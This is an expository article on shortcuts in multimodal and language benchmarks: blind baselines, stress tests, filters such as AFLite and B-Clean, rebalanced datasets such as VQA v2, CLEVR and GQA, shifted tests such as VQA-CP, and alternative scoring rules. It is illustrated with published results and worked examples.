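Training on the test set is normally a serious error, because a model can then score well from memory. Brown and colleagues chose their title to provoke, and they don't recommend the practice to model developers. In their procedure, the designer tests each model only on questions it didn't train on. The designer uses the result to learn about the benchmark, doesn't report it as a measure of the model's skill, and then discards the model.

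The stress test may exaggerate how much ordinary models could exploit, because they never see the answers to the other test questions. Brown and colleagues agree that it doesn't measure how ordinary models perform. For VSI-Bench, the exaggeration seems small. After training on separate questions from the same templates, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7 without the video, close to the 42.7 in the stress test. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and LLaVA-Video-7B trained on more than twice as many questions. If a benchmark has no templates or training set, developers may have no similar data to train on. A high stress-test score then mainly indicates what models could exploit if someone produced such data.

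### What a low blind score means

A benchmark may contain shortcuts even if a blind model scores close to chance after training. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. For example, A in the premise meant "supports" if the hypothesis contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F and "neither" if it contained D. Other pairs worked the same way, so no single code word revealed the label. A model must see both sentences to learn anything from the code words, but it can then get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

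Less obvious examples exist in the original SNLI. A hypothesis-only version of BERT was right 70.1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. For example, it correctly decided that "The young boy is crying" contradicted a premise about which it knew only the word "camera". In SNLI's training examples, children near cameras tend to be smiling. (This may be partly reasonable, since people do usually smile for photographs.)

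A benchmark with images could have the same problem. VSI-Bench's videos come from three collections of room scans. A model that could recognize the collection from the look of the video might learn each collection's typical room size and guess from that. No text-only test would detect this shortcut, because the model needs the video to use it.

A low score may also mean that the blind model was too weak or had too few examples. MMMU provided fewer than 900 questions, and a larger model or more data might reveal patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The score also depends on which text the model sees. The first step in building MMMU-Pro, a harder revision of MMMU, was to remove questions that language models could answer without the image, yet Chandak and colleagues' model still got half of the remaining benchmark's questions right from the answer options alone.

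Different blind models also disagree about which questions are easy to exploit. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, about 60% of the 1,000 VSI-Bench questions with the largest gains were the same, compared with about 21% expected by chance. The language model and the random forest agreed much less. When the researchers used Qwen2-7B to select 200 questions for removal and the forest to select 1,000, only 68 questions were in both sets. Some of this disagreement is probably because the researchers ranked questions by gain for Qwen2-7B and by total bias score for the forest. Both methods still found strong patterns in VSI-Bench as a whole, so the overall result is more reliable than any list of suspect questions.

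### An audit procedure

A designer with a draft benchmark could proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the scores of random guessing and of the best constant answer for each question type. If a constant answer already scores close to 100%, rewrite those questions before going further.
2. Test at least two strong models without the evidence, three times each. Use the ordinary prompt and one that permits guessing, and report refusals separately.
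3. If there are training questions, or templates that can produce them, fine-tune a blind model on them and test it on the benchmark.
4. Cross-validate a blind model on the test questions, with random folds and with folds grouped by image, video or passage. Use the same scoring rule before and after training.
5. If the audit uses handwritten features, shuffle the test fold's answers and confirm that the features stay the same.
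6. Read the questions with the highest bias scores and look for the pattern behind them. Then decide whether to collect more varied answers, rewrite the questions, remove them or accept the problem.
7. Repeat the audit after any change, and publish the blind scores with the benchmark.

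## Rebalancing and removing questions

A benchmark designer who finds that frequent answers score well can change how often each answer is correct, or remove the questions that are easiest to guess. Researchers have tried both for about ten years, but blind models have usually kept part of their advantage.

### A second picture for every question

Goyal and colleagues built the VQA v2 benchmark by giving each question a second photograph for which the answer was different. They showed a crowd worker the question, its answer and 24 photographs that resembled the original. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

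A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it can get at most one right. But workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Some were about objects too small to turn up in similar photographs, and others, such as the color of a banana, had nearly the same answer in every picture. These questions stayed in the benchmark with only one picture. A model that guessed perfectly from the question alone could therefore score about 56%, by getting one answer right for each of the 614,000 questions across roughly 1.09 million combinations of question and picture.

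A question-only model trained on the original benchmark scored 48.2% there and 41.4% on VQA v2. The best model that also used the pictures fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, so the gap between the two only grew from 12.2 to 12.8 points. When the models were trained on VQA v2 instead, with about the same number of questions, the best model scored 56.1% on it and the question-only model 41.5%, a gap of 14.6 points. Training on the paired pictures seems to have made the model rely somewhat more on the image.

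### Leveling the answers

Pairing ensures that no answer is correct for more than half of the paired cases. That is enough for yes/no questions, but a counting benchmark on which "2" is correct half the time is still easy to exploit. A designer who can generate questions by computer can reduce the imbalance further by producing far more than needed and discarding those with common answers.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) did this with computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its program placed every object, so it could work out the answer to any question. It accepted or rejected new questions so that the answers within each family of similar questions were about equally common. Blind models then did no better than guessing on questions about an object's properties. They scored about 12.5% on color, which had eight possible answers, and 33.3% on shape, which had three.

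CLEVR sacrificed realism. Johnson and colleagues warn that someone could handcraft a system for its small world that would fail on real photographs, and they recommend using CLEVR alongside other benchmarks.

In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) applied a milder form of rebalancing to questions about real photographs. They generated 22 million questions from detailed lists of the objects in each picture, with their properties and positions. They then made the most common answers less frequent within each broad group of questions, such as those about colors, and within each narrow group, such as those about the colors of apples. They kept the answers in the same order of frequency, so "red" could remain a more common answer than "green" for apples.

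The table shows both approaches on 1,000 invented counting questions. In the partly leveled version, no answer is more than 1.5 times as common as the next most common one.

| Correct answer | Before | Partly leveled | Fully leveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 550 | 270 | 80 |
| 3 | 250 | 180 | 80 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 320 |
| Score for always answering "2" | 55% | 42% | 25% |

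GQA kept only 1.7 million of its 22 million questions. Giving the most common answer for each narrow group of questions scored 31.3%, but a question-only model scored 41.1%, so it had evidently learned more from the wording than which answers were common. The best model given the pictures scored 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%. *AGQA* (2021) used a similar method on questions about video, cutting 192 million questions to 3.9 million, and still found that most of one leading model's improvement came from patterns in the language. Designers still use the method, for example in *ReasonVQA* (2025).

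Ma, Yong and colleagues (2022) removed questions from SQA3D, their benchmark of questions about 3D rooms, to make the answer distribution more even. The blind version of LEO still came within two points of the sighted one. The team had cut only about 5% of their 35,000 questions, some of them for other reasons, so the rebalancing must have been light.

### Removing what a classifier can predict

Leveling requires the designer to know which pattern to look for. AFLite, an algorithm that first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common sense, instead removes whatever a simple classifier can predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it as follows:

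1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random into a training part and a held-out part, train a simple classifier on the first and test it on the second. Repeat this many times with different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of held-out predictions that got it right.
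4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that they are above a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

They applied it to the sentence pairs of SNLI and cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. The table compares the reduced set with a random selection of the same size.

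| Accuracy on SNLI | All data | Random 92,000 | AFLite's 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The filter removed many examples that a model could label from one sentence. But it lowered the full model's score more than the one-sentence model's, so the gap between them shrank from 20.6 points to 14.1. AFLite's classifiers used both sentences, so the filter also removes examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. People scored ten points lower on what remained, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

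Filtered data may be more useful for training than for measurement. After training on the 182,000 SNLI examples that a milder filter kept, RoBERTa averaged about 60% on the HANS sentence pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. It averaged 46% after training on all of SNLI and 30% after training on 182,000 randomly chosen examples. The filter made little difference on most of the other tests.

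### VSI-Bench with half its questions

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop to remove only what a blind model can exploit. Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, ranks questions by the per-question bias score from their stress test, removes the highest-scoring batch, and retrains the blind model before choosing the next one. Retraining matters because each removal changes the answer prior. For example, if "2" is correct for 55 of 100 counting questions and "3" for 25, removing 40 of the "2"s makes "3" the most common answer.

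They made the benchmark they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with handwritten filters instead of this loop. Each type of question had its own filter, which used only statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The table gives the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on questions from the same templates.

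| Test questions | With video | Without video | Sighted-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random 46% of VSI-Bench | | | 12.4 |

A lower blind score alone would be weak evidence of a better benchmark, since a designer can lower any score by removing the questions that a model gets right. Removing the same number of questions at random is a useful control because it shows how much the gap changes when the benchmark simply gets smaller. Over ten random selections, the gap averaged 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the observed gap of 16.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

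Unlike random selection, the filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy ones grew from 4% to 9% of the benchmark and the medium ones shrank from 7% to 2%. A difference between a model's scores on the two versions may therefore partly reflect the new mix, and Brown and colleagues advise against using the smaller version as a direct replacement.

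But the change in mix can't explain all of the wider gap. When Brown and colleagues used the automated loop to remove the same share of every question type, which preserves the mix, the gap still widened to 14.1, compared with 12.2 for random removal. A smaller automated cut, of 19.5% of the questions, barely changed the gap.

The published scores also imply that, on the removed questions, the fine-tuned model averaged about 64 points with the video and 56 without it. The video helped on those questions too, but less than on the ones that remained. The remaining questions are still exploitable, since fine-tuning raised the score without the video on them from 20.3 to 32.0.

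Brown and colleagues did not repeat their stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and they warn that removing questions can create new answer priors. For example, the debiased benchmark's size questions now underrepresent objects of typical size, so a guess based on the typical size of a dishwasher is more likely to be wrong than it would be in a real kitchen. A cleaner selection can even be easier to exploit, as happened with GoldenSwag, the corrected subset of HellaSwag.

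### Keeping only the questions that no model guessed

Asadi and colleagues proposed a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a given group of models. Each model first answers the benchmark without the images. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right, and test all the models on the rest with the images. They can also train a text-only model and remove the questions it can answer, but Asadi and colleagues left this optional step out of their own tests.

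B-Clean was applied to three benchmarks using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has medical exam questions. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
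| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean would remove 49% of MicroVQA's questions even if none of them contained a clue. Each question has five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and three models guessing independently would all miss a question with probability 0.8³, or 51%. The removal of three quarters of the questions therefore doesn't show that all of those questions give their answers away.

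The real models beat random guessing on MicroVQA, with blind scores of 44%, 45% and 32%. The filter removed 77% of the benchmark, close to the 79% it would have removed if the models' successes had been independent of each other. A question that one model answered blind was thus only slightly more likely than average to be answerable by the others. This suggests that the models used different clues, or that luck played a large part. They agreed more on the other two benchmarks, where the filter removed about 75% of the questions, compared with the 82% and 85% it would have removed if their successes had been independent.

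If luck alone determined which questions were removed, they would be no easier than the others, and scores with images would stay the same. Yet GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the score expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues interpret the declines as a sign that the models got part of their original scores without using the images. The filter can also lower scores by removing easy questions, as with Real-3DQA, but that shouldn't push a model below 20%.

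A reversed prior could push a model's score below chance. The text of an ordinary question makes the right answer somewhat easier to guess, but here the answer that the text suggested to each model is always wrong. GPT-5.1's blind answer is wrong on all 240 remaining questions because the filter removed every question on which it was right. If GPT-5.1 learned nothing from the image, repeated its blind answer on a quarter of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 0.75 × 20% = 15%. It could also get that score by using the image successfully on some questions and repeating its blind answer on more of the others.

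The reversal is easiest to see with yes/no questions. If a designer removes every question that one blind model answered correctly, the correct answer to each remaining question is the opposite of the one the model gave. Similarly, if every blind model always answers "2" to counting questions, the filtered test contains no counting questions whose correct answer is "2".

The evidence for a reversal on MicroVQA is suggestive but not strong. GPT-5.1 got 37 of the 240 questions right, and a random guesser would score that low about one time in 20. The two Gemini models scored slightly above 20%. Rerunning the blind test on the 240 questions would be a simple check. The models' answers vary between runs, so the second blind score would probably not be exactly zero. That score would be a better baseline than 20% for judging what the images added.

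The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the new differences are small. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to one point (about five questions) behind. Asadi and colleagues advise using B-Clean scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

### Will the next model find the same questions hard?

A filter can require stronger evidence before it removes a question. *ExAct* (2025), a benchmark of expert commentary on videos, removes a five-option question only if more than 20% of the blind models answer it correctly. With five models, at least two must be correct, and if all five guessed at random, the filter would remove 26% of the questions.

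*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reduced the effect of luck much further. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options, but not the questions, from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The model tried each of the 11,990 four-option items eight times, with the options shuffled, and he removed an item if the model was right at least five times. A random guesser would do that on 2.7% of items. The filter kept 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

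GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the questions. Of 18 models that Ovcharov tested on the filtered items, 14 scored within about three points of chance after he corrected for their tendency to choose certain answer positions. The filter therefore prevented most models from scoring well without the questions, but not the strongest ones, which are usually the ones people most want to measure.

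GPT-5.6 may just know more law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one refers to "various everyday transactions". A model that knows the wording of the civil code can pick the correct option without reading the question. Benchmark designers might accept this if they want to test legal knowledge, but they should not if they want to test reasoning about the question.

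Ovcharov also tried rewriting the wrong options, which lowered the score without the questions to 16.8%. He considers this just as exploitable, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks right. But the simplest way to do this, rejecting the favored option and choosing at random among the other three, would gain little, scoring about 28%.

### Can balancing ever finish?

These results bear on an older dispute about whether designers can remove every misleading pattern. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in complex language tasks, any link between a single word and an answer is spurious. The word "amazing" usually signals a good review, for example, but a negation or sarcasm can reverse it. In an ideal dataset, every answer would be equally likely whichever single word one looked at:

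p(y | x) = 1/k

where x is a word, y is an answer and k is the number of possible answers. They also show that when the people writing the examples have biases, realistic datasets deviate from this ideal more and more as they grow. Collecting more data in the same way therefore won't solve the problem.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything is too much. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the pairs, and it will then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

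A designer could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. But if every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common with every label, the text contains no information about the label for a model to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove all the spurious patterns and keep the useful ones.

For benchmarks with pictures or video, rebalancing can stop once the answers are equally common for every wording of the question and the picture still determines which one is correct. CLEVR comes close to this for questions about an object's properties. A stopping point is harder to find for text-only benchmarks, where the clues and the evidence are often the same words. Even a perfectly balanced set of questions can't prevent a shortcut that involves the picture, such as recognizing which collection a video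 came from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Someone who asks "Who is the president of the United States?" usually means the current president, and a model needs such default assumptions to understand ordinary language. They would rather give models more context, let them decline to answer when they have too little of it, and rely less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

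*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) divides misleading features into two kinds. Some are irrelevant, such as the director's name in a film review. Others are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not", which a model has to interpret together with the rest of the sentence. Balancing works for irrelevant features, but it does not make a model perform equally well with and without a necessary one. The word "dishwasher" in a question about size seems to be a necessary feature. It makes the answer easy to guess, but the model also needs it to identify the object.

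Past benchmarks partly support the pessimists. HellaSwag's designers used 2019 models to filter its wrong answers, and the best model at release scored 47%. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that a later model reached 93%, and that models essentially solved several such datasets within a year or two. Some of this was surely real progress, but Chandak and colleagues' model later scored 87% on HellaSwag from the options alone, so the filter had left many patterns that a stronger model could use. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some spurious patterns and can help models generalize.

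### What each repair costs

| Repair | Example | Questions left | Cost in coverage | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second picture | VQA v2 | 178% | None, but 22% have no partner | Unusual scenes become more common |
| Level generated questions | GQA | 8% | Small, as 1.7 million remain | Common answers become too rare |
| Remove by answer statistics | VSI-Bench-Debiased | 46% | Some question types nearly disappear | Typical objects become too rare |
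| Remove what blind models get right | B-Clean | 23–26% | Most questions, many by luck | Plausible guesses become wrong |
| Rewrite the wrong options | Judges' exam | 100% | None | Correct options may start to look wrong |

For a benchmark built from templates, resampling is usually the best choice because new questions are easy to generate. If "5" is correct for 8% of counting questions, a designer who wants 250 questions for each answer from 2 to 5 needs about 3,125 candidates. However, resampling may also change the mix of rooms. Rooms with five chairs are more often dining rooms or offices, so a model could learn to guess the number from the kind of room.

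When experts have to write each question, discarding three quarters of them wastes most of that work, so rewriting is more attractive. *HumanSightBench* (2026) checks each candidate question without the image, and rewrites or removes it if the wording, common expectations or patterns in the dataset give the answer away.

A designer can also keep every question and label the guessable ones. Gururangan and colleagues did this in 2018 by using their classifier to divide existing test sets into "easy" and "hard" parts. The test keeps its full coverage, and anyone who later finds a better way to identify guessable questions can divide it again.

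## Changing the train-test split or the scoring rule

Designers can also keep every question but change which ones go into the training and test sets, or change how correct answers add up to a score. Either change can reduce how much a model gains by giving frequent answers. But once developers know about the change, they may be able to exploit it, as happened with VQA-CP, the best-known example.

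### Reversing the answer prior

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the questions of the two VQA benchmarks to make a shifted test called VQA-CP (CP for "changing priors"). They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same correct answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" were in the same group if both answers were "white". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set.

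For any question type, an answer that is correct in training is therefore almost never correct in the test. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Most of the test answers still appeared in training, but with other types of question. In the second version, the 1,000 most common training answers covered about 96% of the test answers.

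The table compares models trained and tested on the second VQA benchmark with the same models trained and tested on its rearranged version. SAN was a widely used model at the time, and MCB had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only model | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

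SAN scored 38.4% on the yes/no questions, well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so the training frequencies seem to have misled it. SAN may still have used the pictures, because a model that combines an unclear picture with expectations from training will also make more mistakes when the frequencies are reversed. VQA-CP shows that a model relies on the answer prior, but it is a poor measure of accuracy in ordinary use, where frequencies rarely reverse.

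### Penalizing what the question alone can predict

VQA-CP inspired many methods for training models to rely less on the question. Several of them train with a second model that sees only the question or its type, and discard that model before the test.

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) trains the two models against each other. The question-only model learns to guess the answer from the main model's internal representation of the question, and the main model learns to answer correctly while making those guesses fail. If the penalty for successful guesses is too strong, the representation loses even basic information, such as the fact that a "What color" question calls for a color.

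*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) instead used the question-only model to adjust how much the main model learns from each example. Suppose the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 80% for a picture of a yellow banana. The question-only model also favors "yellow", which raises the combined probability to 94% and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from this example. If the banana is green, the question-only model lowers the probability of "green" from about 50% to 30%. This raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learns more.

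Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a model that knew only the question type. They then multiplied its probabilities by the main model's during training:

combined probability ∝ main model's probability × type-only model's probability

If the type-only model already gives "2" a probability of 55%, the main model can't reduce the loss by learning that "2" is common, so it has to learn something else. One version of the method also learns how much weight to give the type-only model on each question. Ma and colleagues' reweighted training for 3D models follows the same idea, giving more weight to answers to which a blind model assigns low probability.

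These methods raised scores on VQA-CP, but mostly on yes/no questions. RUBi raised accuracy from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on questions about numbers, while accuracy on all other questions stayed at 43.2%. In a comparison by Cadene and colleagues, the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues raised yes/no accuracy by 23 points but lowered accuracy on the other questions by almost 11. If these models had become better at using pictures, they should also have improved on the other questions, which include naming colors and objects.

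### Random answers that beat the published methods

Yes/no questions are the easiest to exploit when the test set reverses the training prior. If nearly all the training answers for a question type are "no", a developer who knows how VQA-CP was built can expect nearly all the test answers to be "yes".

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that does only this. For each of 65 question types, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then picks answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those frequencies. If the training answers are 90% "no" and 10% "yes", the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so the program answers "yes" 90% of the time. It never uses the picture, and it uses only the first few words of the question.

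They also tried two changes to an ordinary model. One discarded the model's top-ranked answer and used the second-ranked one. The other showed the model questions with the wrong pictures during training and penalized it for giving the correct answer a high probability. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the usual answers are still common.

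| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Random, training frequencies | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Second choice | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| Wrong-picture training | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
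| Best published methods | 72.8% | 31.1% | 47.2% | 52.0% | |

A program that picks answers at random, with inverted frequencies, beats every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. A simple classifier can identify these questions from their wording, so a developer could use the random program for them and the ordinary model for the rest. Based on the figures in the table, this combination would score about 56%, more than any published method, although it would be no better than the ordinary model at using pictures.

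Teney and colleagues found that most published methods relied on knowing how VQA-CP was built, and that many inverted the answer frequencies, explicitly or implicitly. A method can do this without its developers intending it. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most developers chose their settings by looking at test scores. Clark and colleagues, for example, did this for one version of their method and called it an important caveat. When settings are chosen this way, a penalty strong enough to reverse a model's usual answers will look best.

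Researchers also tended to hide, unintentionally, how much accuracy these methods lose on ordinary questions. To check this, they retrained the model on VQA v2, where the paired pictures make the answers more even and the penalty has less effect. With wrong-picture training, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than the ordinary model's after retraining on VQA v2, but 10.5 points lower on the questions held out from VQA-CP's own training set.

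Teney and colleagues made three recommendations for anyone who continues to use VQA-CP:

1. Test the same trained model on both shifted and ordinary questions, using a random 8,000 held out from the training set for the latter.
2. Concentrate on the questions that have neither yes/no nor numerical answers, because they are much harder to guess.
3. Find out where an improvement comes from. Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, check that a stronger penalty has a larger effect, and average small gains over several training runs.

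Changing the answer frequencies between training and test only tests whether a model uses the evidence if neither the model nor the people who tune it can predict the new frequencies. A developer who knows that the frequent answers have become rare can use this to guess, much as they could if they knew the frequencies had stayed the same.

### Testing on rare answers

Later designers mostly left the training set alone and selected unusual questions from an ordinary test set. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, did this with GQA to make GQA-OOD (short for "out of distribution"). They grouped questions by form and subject, such as the color of roses, and kept the groups with the most uneven answers. An answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For example,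 if the answers to 100 questions about the color of roses are red (70), white (15), pink (10) and blue (5), the average answer occurs 25 times and the limit is 30, so every answer except red is rare.

One advantage over VQA-CP is that the same model gets separate scores for common and rare answers. LXMERT, the best model tested, scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones. A question-only model scored 34.8% and 24.0%.

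To check that the measure worked, they trained one model on GQA's balanced questions and another on the original, less balanced ones. The model trained on balanced questions scored 60.7% overall and the other 59.8%, but on the rarest answers they scored 24.6% and 18.3%.

They also retested RUBi and two of the methods from Clark and colleagues. All three lowered accuracy on questions with rare answers, from 42.1% for the ordinary model to between 30.8% and 35.7%. One of the methods had raised the same model's score on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%. This strongly suggests that much of the improvement on VQA-CP depended on the reversed frequencies.

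A model can score low on rare answers without ignoring the picture. Kervadec and colleagues also tested a model that received a correct list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture itself, and it was almost equally accurate on rare and common answers. Ordinary models may therefore give frequent answers partly because they don't recognize objects well enough, so improving their vision might help more than penalizing guesses.

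### Counterexamples to simple rules

GQA-OOD and VQA-CP target shortcuts that depend on the question. A model can also combine a word in the question with an object in the picture. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for such rules. One rule predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training questions it matched, but it fails when someone asks what sport people are playing on the field in the background and the answer is soccer.

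The search found about 1.1 million rules, roughly 90% of which used both words and objects. The researchers then selected the 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer, and called this set VQA-CE, for "counterexamples". UpDown, the standard model in this research, scored 63.5% on all the validation questions and 33.9% on the counterexamples.

Seven methods for reducing shortcuts changed UpDown's score on the counterexamples by between −1.7 and +0.5 points. The method that did best on VQA-CP scored 59.0% there, against UpDown's 39.7%, but it gained less than half a point on the counterexamples and lost almost 15 points on the easier questions.

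The large drop on counterexamples is hard to interpret by itself, because questions that defeat every rule are probably also harder in other ways. Better evidence comes from the wrong answers. One rule predicts "skateboarding" for certain questions about sport when there is a skateboard in the picture. It matched 31 validation questions and was wrong on about four. UpDown and another model gave the rule's answer on all 31, while a question-only model never did. (The researchers chose this rule from a very large number because it agreed so well with the models, so some such matches could be coincidences.)

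### Several shortcuts at once

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces nine shifted test sets built from VQA v2, because a model that avoids one shortcut may still use another. Each set contains questions whose answers are rare given a particular clue, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the picture or a combination of these. The benchmark, VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), also has an ordinary test set. Models train on a random 70% of the questions. LMH is one of the methods from Clark and colleagues, applied here to UpDown.

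| Model | VQA-CP v2 | Ordinary test | Average of the nine shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 41.6% | 65.2% | 46.8% |
| UpDown with LMH | 52.0% | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| LXMERT | 47.2% | 72.2% | 53.7% |

LMH scores higher than LXMERT on VQA-CP, but LXMERT is well ahead on both of the other measures. LMH beat UpDown on only three of the nine shifted tests, each time by less than one point. Si and colleagues credit LXMERT's success to its pretraining on large numbers of pictures with text. However, the gap between its ordinary and shifted scores is 18.5 points, almost the same as UpDown's 18.4. LXMERT answers more questions of every kind correctly, but it doesn't seem to depend less on common patterns.

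Researchers disagree about whether developers should see examples of a shift before the final test. GQA-OOD includes a validation set with rare answers so that developers don't have to tune on the test set. Si and colleagues object that this still reveals the shift, which developers wouldn't know about in real use. In their experiments, a method called SSL beat UpDown by 0.2 points when they chose the model by its score on the shifted test set, and by 0.3 points when they used a shifted validation set. With an ordinary validation set, SSL scored 1.2 points below UpDown.

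### Shifted tests that miss shortcuts

Many researchers test for shortcuts more simply, by running a model on a different dataset. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked how well this works for reading comprehension. They measured how much models trained on the SQuAD dataset relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they compared a model's accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut works with its accuracy on those where it doesn't.

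They then ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and by accuracy on five other datasets. The TriviaQA ranking agreed well with the shortcut ranking (rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of about 0.8). The correlation was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, but it was 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test, even though that test's questions come from the same source as the training data.

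One likely reason is that different datasets contain the same shortcuts. When the researchers trained a model on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead, it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that also works on the new dataset will raise the score there, so testing on that dataset can't reveal it. These shortcuts concern where the answer is in a passage, and the datasets weren't designed to change how often each answer was correct. But the same problem would arise if a counting test used new rooms and "2" was still the usual answer.

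### Changing how answers add up

Changing the scoring rule can reduce the benefit of guessing frequent answers without adding any new questions. Suppose a test has 100 counting questions, and the correct answer is "2" for 55 of them, "3" for 25, "4" for 12 and "5" for 8. The table shows the scores of three invented models. Model A always answers "2". Model B can solve half of the questions for each correct answer and says "2" to the rest. Model C can solve 60% and picks one of the four numbers at random for the rest.

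| Scoring rule | Model A (solves 0%) | Model B (solves 50%) | Model C (solves 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 55% | 77.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy averaged over answers | 25% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Ordinary accuracy, corrected for random guessing | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Averaged accuracy, corrected for random guessing | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Sighted-blind gap | 0 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Both questions in a matched pair correct | 0% | 37.5% | 49% |

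Ordinary accuracy ranks B above C, although C can solve more questions. Correcting for random guessing doesn't change this, because B's guesses are better than random.

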